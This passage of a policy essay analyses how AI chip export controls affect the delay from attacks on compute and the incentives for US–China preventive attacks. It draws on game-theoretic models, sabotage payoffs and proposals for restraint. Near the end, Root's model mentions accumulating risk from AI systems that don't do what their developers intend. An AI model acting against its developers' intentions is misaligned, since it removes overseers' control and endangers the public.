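The victim can also shorten the delay by pooling its remaining chips. The delay model assumes that the government gives the leading AI company nine tenths of the surviving compute and of everything built later, and that the company uses it only for research and training. Before the attack, much of the company's compute was serving customers. In the model, the pooling and the shift away from serving customers together nearly cancel the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip production.

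Giving the surviving compute to the leading company has a large effect because, as Epoch AI finds, the leading AI companies use only a minority of the world's AI compute. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, and its leading company has 10 of them and uses 37 percent of those to serve customers. That leaves the company 6.3 units for research. If an attack destroys 90 of the country's units and the government gives the company nine of the remaining ten for research, the company has over 40 percent more research compute than before the attack.

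The country is much worse off, and the company may still grow more slowly than it had planned. But if the attacker hits only chip production, pooling chips can leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could frighten Washington into concentrating American chips in a single project.

Pooling would probably be harder than the model assumes. The surviving chips would be of different types and in different places, so they would be hard to link for a large training run. Banks and hospitals that rent computing power would also object to losing it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, so the share of compute left to pool may also be shrinking.

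A government can also pool its chips without being attacked. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will respond to its shortage of compute by pooling chips into clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs, so that at least one Chinese developer can come close to the American ones. If China does this because of export controls, it will have less to gain from pooling after an attack.

### Export controls as a cut in supply

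Export controls limit how many chips a rival can add but don't affect the ones it has. By the logic of the delay model, they resemble an attack on chip production, the more effective kind of attack, without the violence. They work best when imposed early. A company may need six to 12 months to buy and install new chips, and another six to 18 to develop a model with them, so a control imposed in the final year would do little. Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer to have an effect.

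The great advantage of export controls over an attack is that a government can impose them before it has much evidence of danger. Refusing a licence takes few resources and doesn't provoke a missile strike in return. Destroying a chip factory in Taiwan would also deprive American companies of chips, whereas an export control can stop sales to China alone. This is a good argument for the replacement claim, because a government can deny chips when doing so would do the most good, but probably can't use force at that point.

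However, the comparison makes the actual controls look more effective than they are, because the attack on production in the delay model removes over 90 percent of new supply for years. In the worked example, cutting supply by half two years before the goal delays the country by only seven months. A cut of 90 percent delays it by 24 months, and a cut of 99 percent by 49. A control that lets through a tenth of the chips therefore delays the country about half as long as one that lets through a hundredth.

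CNAS (2026) reports that chip production is now the bottleneck in building more compute. This gives the United States more leverage over buyers, and means that a chip sold to China may be one that an American company can't have.

If Washington decided it needed to stop a Chinese project within weeks, tightening export controls wouldn't help, and only sabotage or an attack on data centres might. Years of earlier controls wouldn't make such an attack much more effective. In the worked example, destroying 90 percent of existing compute a month before the goal delays the country by about seven months, even if its supply has been cut by 90 percent since the start. Its remaining supply still triples every year, so it replaces the losses about as quickly as it would without the controls.

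### What could make the delay longer or shorter

Estimates of the delay from attacking existing chips depend most on the assumption that compute grows quickly. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a project on Europe's future in AI, estimates that growth in world AI compute has slowed from 3.4 times a year to about 2.2, and projects that it will fall to 1.25 times a year by 2031. The main reason for the slowdown is a shortage of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. If compute grew by only 25 percent a year, a country that lost 90 percent of its compute two years before it would have reached the goal would be delayed by about two years, compared with one month if compute tripled each year.

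The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has apparently also lowered its growth forecast. In 2025 it expected the world's AI compute to use 435 gigawatts of electricity by 2030, but another version of the Europe 2031 forecast gives the group's newer figure as 300. The slowdown will come too late to matter much if superintelligence arrives in the next few years, but if it arrives in the 2030s, data centres will be much harder to replace than the delay model implies.

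The delay also depends on how quickly AI systems can improve AI. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes this with a number called r. After AI systems take over the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. r is lower if the difficulty of finding good ideas rises faster, or if adding researchers helps less. Nobody knows what r will be for future AI systems.

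If r is high, a rival is more likely to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, which gives the attacker more reason to strike. But better algorithms would also soon make up for the lost chips, so an attack would delay the rival only briefly. If r is low, the delay would be longer, but there would be less reason to attack. Even a short delay could be valuable to an attacker that was only a few months behind and expected to use the time to overtake.

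Better algorithms can't fully replace chips, though. A related estimate is that, once AI systems are doing much of the work, a company that permanently loses nine tenths of its research compute would take about six times as long to make the same progress as one whose compute stays constant, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to eight times. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company can keep improving its algorithms with fewer chips. This is another reason to expect a lasting limit on compute to cause much more delay than a single attack.

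Experience so far suggests that a shortage of compute delays a follower less than these calculations imply. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at about ten to one. In the worked example, a tenfold shortage means a delay of 25 months, yet recent tests put the best Chinese models only four to seven months behind. Followers can copy the leader, and China could still do so after an attack, whereas an American company in the lead would have nobody ahead of it to learn from.

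The delay model also assumes that the victim keeps building as fast as it had planned. Investors and insurers might well refuse to fund or insure data centres that a foreign air force had just shown it could destroy, which would lengthen the delay unless the government took over the cost. But the government might respond to the attack by spending far more than before, as Iraq did after losing Osirak. An attack could also push the victim's project into secret, fortified sites under military control, where foreign inspectors and safety researchers would have little access. An attacker that wanted more time to make AI safe might then struggle to use the extra years for that purpose.

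China's falling share is the least certain of the model's inputs. The starting figure of 14 percent rests on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counted both chips and the work that Chinese AI companies need them for, and got almost the same result each way. The fall to 9 percent assumes that Washington will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and rented compute. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, with a wide margin of error. Cutting 14 percent by a third leaves about 9, so the assumption is roughly equivalent to ending smuggling altogether without China replacing the lost chips. The November 2026 rule on rented compute makes some fall more likely, but China's own chip production could offset it.

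Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have about 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2030, but this can't be compared directly with the delay model's 9 percent because it measures compute by electricity, and Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Another version of the forecast puts China's current share at 11.5 percent by electricity but only about 5 percent by performance. If that ratio held, 15 percent by electricity would be 6 or 7 percent by performance, which is below the model's figure. The estimates of China's current share differ by more than the fall the model assumes.

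An error in China's share of world compute would change the estimated American lead more than the estimated delay from an attack, because losses in the model are a percentage of whatever compute a country has. In the worked example, a fall in that share from 14 to 9 percent would by itself set China back by about five months.

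## Which state would attack, and how denial changes its reasons

The delay model takes the decision to attack as given. That decision would depend on what each government's leaders expect from the other's AI, and chip controls affect those expectations in both Washington and Beijing.

### What pushes a government towards attack

Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that shape the pressure for a preventive attack. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes four from the version RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

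- the shift in power that leaders expect
- how well each way of preventing it would work
- what each would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The pressure to attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

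Chip controls reduce the shift in power toward China that Washington fears, and they give Washington a less damaging way to prevent that shift than force. They also lead Beijing to expect a larger shift in America's favour and to see American hostility as more permanent.

Beliefs about AGI also seem to influence what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. The participants risked nothing by recommending this, so the exercises are only modest evidence of how real leaders would act.

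### A monopoly worth defending

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and found that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The RAND version still rates war as unlikely, but it compares preventive attacks instead of preventive wars. Attacks are a wider category because a government can sabotage a data centre without starting a war.

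The four variables suggest why a monopoly might be the more dangerous case. A government trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has to risk war over a system that doesn't exist yet and may disappoint, whereas a government that already has AGI knows what the system can do and what it would lose if a rival had it too. It may also have used AGI to improve its weapons, so it would expect to lose less by attacking.

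If export controls achieve "as large of a lead as possible", the United States may build AGI first and then see China getting close to building it too. By then, as in the worked example on delay, cutting off new chips would delay China far less than also destroying its existing chips. Successful controls could therefore give the United States a monopoly on AGI that it could preserve for long only by force.

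A lead in AI would not necessarily cause the United States to attack. It had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting them. A longer lead also gives Washington more time to negotiate or build defences. And American companies might reach AGI first even without export controls, so the controls are responsible only for what they add to that lead.

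### China as the declining state

If AI matters as much as the case for strict controls implies, China grows weaker relative to the United States every year the controls work, even if its own models keep improving.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about racing to superintelligence. The United States might race because it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. But if both beliefs are true, its rivals have strong reasons to stop it, and the race could lead to a great-power war. The same reasoning applies to denial, so an official who thinks the American lead will be decisive should expect Beijing to resist it.

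In the bargaining model, the cost of a nuclear war was enough to keep the peace, because a declining state that didn't fight would at worst end up with nothing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a worse outcome, in which powerful AI lets the United States threaten another country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling". Let V be what the other country would lose if trampled, c the cost to it of a preventive conflict, and p the chance that the United States would trample it. The other country keeps the peace only if p is no greater than c/V.

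The table applies this to China with invented numbers. V is 100, and China loses 90 from a nuclear war and 2 from sabotage. The formula assumes that attacking always removes the danger, so the last column adjusts for the chance that an attack fails.

| China's choice | Expected cost | Chance it works | China attacks if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 90 | 100% | 90% |
| Sabotage, with no retaliation | 2 | 50% | 4% |
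| Sabotage, with a 10% risk of nuclear war | 11 | 50% | 22% |

A low p could thus justify sabotage that looks safe, but only a p close to 100 percent could justify a nuclear war. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may not be sure that AI can give such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it this way. If Chinese leaders put the chances of these three things being true at 30, 50 and 20 percent, p is only 3 percent.

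The actual fear among China's leaders may be lower still. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which would be odd if its leaders thought their survival depended on the result. But the fact that private companies lead American AI development may not reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, the maker of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

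### Sabotage or theft

Sabotaging American projects would be China's most direct response, but wrecking the leading project would leave China with less to copy. Stealing that project's model would usually be better. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

If chip controls hold and American companies stop publishing, keep their best models for internal use and protect them well, China could neither buy the chips nor copy the models. It would then have much less to lose from sabotage. Chip controls and better security are each reasonable, but together they remove China's peaceful ways of keeping up.

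Secrecy makes sabotage more attractive and more dangerous. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that a threat to retaliate is weaker if the victim may not know who attacked. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems, and that both sides could then expect to win.

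### Taiwan's chip plants

More specifically, denial reduces China's stake in TSMC's plants. Suppose China would lose 100 units of value without Taiwan's chips, 20 of them from advanced AI chips. If American rules already keep those AI chips out of China, destroying the plants would deprive it of only 80. America would lose as much as before, because its AI companies still depend on the plants. This is a small example of the general theory that lost trade makes war more likely by leaving countries with less to lose.

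If China wanted to slow American AI, the plants would also be a better target than American data centres, because attacks on chip production cause the longest delays. China could stop deliveries with a blockade, without bombing American soil. Washington could offset some of the delay, though, by pooling the chips it already had.

Defense Priorities, a think tank wary of American military commitments, argued around the time the controls began that chips would carry little weight in a decision to invade Taiwan. It said the plants would be a "hollow prize", because the United States and its allies could cut off the machines and materials they need. Fighting might also damage the plants, and China would struggle to keep their engineers. A Chinese economist had urged China to seize TSMC if it ever faced sanctions like Russia's, but doing so wouldn't secure the machines and materials.

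On this view, the plants are also a weak deterrent. Taiwan's leaders have described them as a "silicon shield", but Beijing may accept enormous economic losses if it thinks it is otherwise losing Taiwan for good. If so, a loss of, say, 100 wouldn't stop an invasion, and reducing it to 80 makes little difference. China still buys older Taiwanese chips and assembles phones and computers that contain newer ones, so most of its stake in the plants remains.

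Timing may matter more. Defense Priorities warns that American efforts to deter China could encourage Beijing to act early by making it think its chance to take Taiwan is disappearing. New chip plants in the United States could have a similar but weaker effect, because an attack on Taiwan would do little to slow American AI development once America makes enough of its best chips at home.

### A bargain for chips

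China could instead offer rare earths, or limits on how it uses computing power, in return for chips. Mueller lists transparency and technology-sharing agreements among the ways to make peace more attractive than an attack. Washington could deliver the chips in yearly instalments, so that Beijing would always have a future delivery to lose.

American policy makes such a deal difficult. Washington says its security controls are not open to bargaining, and its reversals over the H20 would give Beijing reason to doubt that deliveries would continue. Washington would also be supplying the computing power it fears, and if the deal broke down, China would keep the chips it had already received.

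### Reasons to expect no attack

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason. James Fearon, in the same RAND collection as Mueller, doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker couldn't test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. He concludes that even a country with huge AI-driven advantages in wealth and conventional forces couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

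If he is right, the threat of retaliation protects China's survival as well as American data centres. China would have less to fear from an American lead, so it would have less reason to attack.

Doubt about AGI probably helps prevent an attack too, since leaders may avoid great risks while they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. But RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the summary of a paper on preventive action, suggests that uncertainty could also make the pressure to act especially strong.

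In the collection, Sarah Kreps sees the long, ambiguous period before AGI as the main source of danger, and argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, chip controls may add to the danger by prolonging the ambiguous period and giving Chinese companies reasons to hide what they have. But her argument depends on rivals becoming more open as they race, and there is little reason to expect that under the controls.

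War over computing power would also be hard to justify. A president would have to tell the public that a company's training run was worth risking American cities, although nobody had been attacked and no territory was at stake. Governments have fought over oil and railways, but leaders could see how those helped an army, whereas the military value of the next AI model is mostly a forecast.

A leader who believes otherwise might still attack. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, even if those expectations are wrong. Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

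### Root's sabotage game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, is more pessimistic. It first models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperation. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

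The table uses made-up payoffs to show the logic, with the American payoff first.

| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China each gain 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end up with a payoff of 1. Each would have had 3 if neither had sabotaged.

Repeating such a game usually makes cooperation easier, because a country that cheats loses its rival's cooperation later. If each country values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's, and both refrain from sabotage forever, each gets a total of 30. A country that sabotages its rival once and then faces mutual sabotage forever gets only 13.

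Root finds that repetition makes the AI race less stable. The possibility of "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes makes it even less stable. One likely reason is that a country might win the race for good and never face punishment. Suppose a year of unanswered sabotage could give the saboteur a permanent lead worth 10 a year. With the payoffs above, sabotage becomes worthwhile once the chance of gaining that lead exceeds about 21 percent. Secrecy also makes cooperation harder, since a country can't punish sabotage it mistakes for a software fault.

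Root's final version adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or AI systems that don't do what their developers intend. These risks could make cooperation possible again. A 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year adds up to about 33 percent over 20 years. Because they might not survive to enjoy the prize, both countries may prefer a slower, safer path to it.

Root's result is compatible with a low probability of war, because the countries in the one-shot game sabotage each other but do not necessarily fight. Even the sabotage depends on a low expected penalty, since a penalty of more than 1 in the table would make refraining the better choice for both. The case for expecting peace is essentially that nuclear powers face a larger penalty than that, which is more convincing for a missile strike than for a quiet cyberattack.

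### Restraint and resilience while the controls stay

Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate restraint, by convincing its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI made that possible. In terms of the earlier formula, this would lower p. They suggest several measures that need no new technology:

- regular talks with rivals about how the United States would use powerful AI
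- respect for other countries' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their AI systems to behave
- more power for Congress over first strikes and covert action
- fuller reports to Congress about secret weapons programmes that use AI

They admit that each measure would probably be too weak alone, but think several together might reassure a rival that already has doubts about the danger.

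The main weakness of a promise made now is that it may not bind a much more powerful country later. In the model, a penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive United States would gain by dominating its rival. A country with AGI could easily pay a fine that looks enormous today. Spending money upfront to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable.

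American intentions may also change with a new president, as they did over the Iran agreement.

Patell and Guest also describe stronger but much more speculative commitments. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only after an attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. Placing chips beyond American control would also go against the approach of the export controls.

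The controls also make Washington's promise of restraint harder to believe because the promise would have to stay credible for longer. Patell and Guest note that a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up or finds some other source of strength. Strict controls are meant to delay this.

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy doesn't depend on Chinese trust. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They propose resilient AI infrastructure and defences against AI-enabled weapons to avoid disaster however AGI develops, and they say explicitly that the strategy isn't a plan for winning the race or slowing it down. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that AGI development wouldn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

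The main weakness of denial is that it makes an attack less useful without removing the fear behind it. If Chinese leaders thought American AI threatened their survival, they would find a well-protected American programme even more alarming. Dispersing and hardening data centres would also take years, and China might decide to sabotage them while it still could.

Protecting one side's data centres still leaves the other side's exposed. If a shortage of chips leads China to concentrate them in a few large clusters, its leading project becomes easier to destroy, and the United States becomes the state tempted to attack. To reduce the danger on both sides, the United States would have to accept China dispersing and protecting its data centres too, even though this would make a later American attack less effective.
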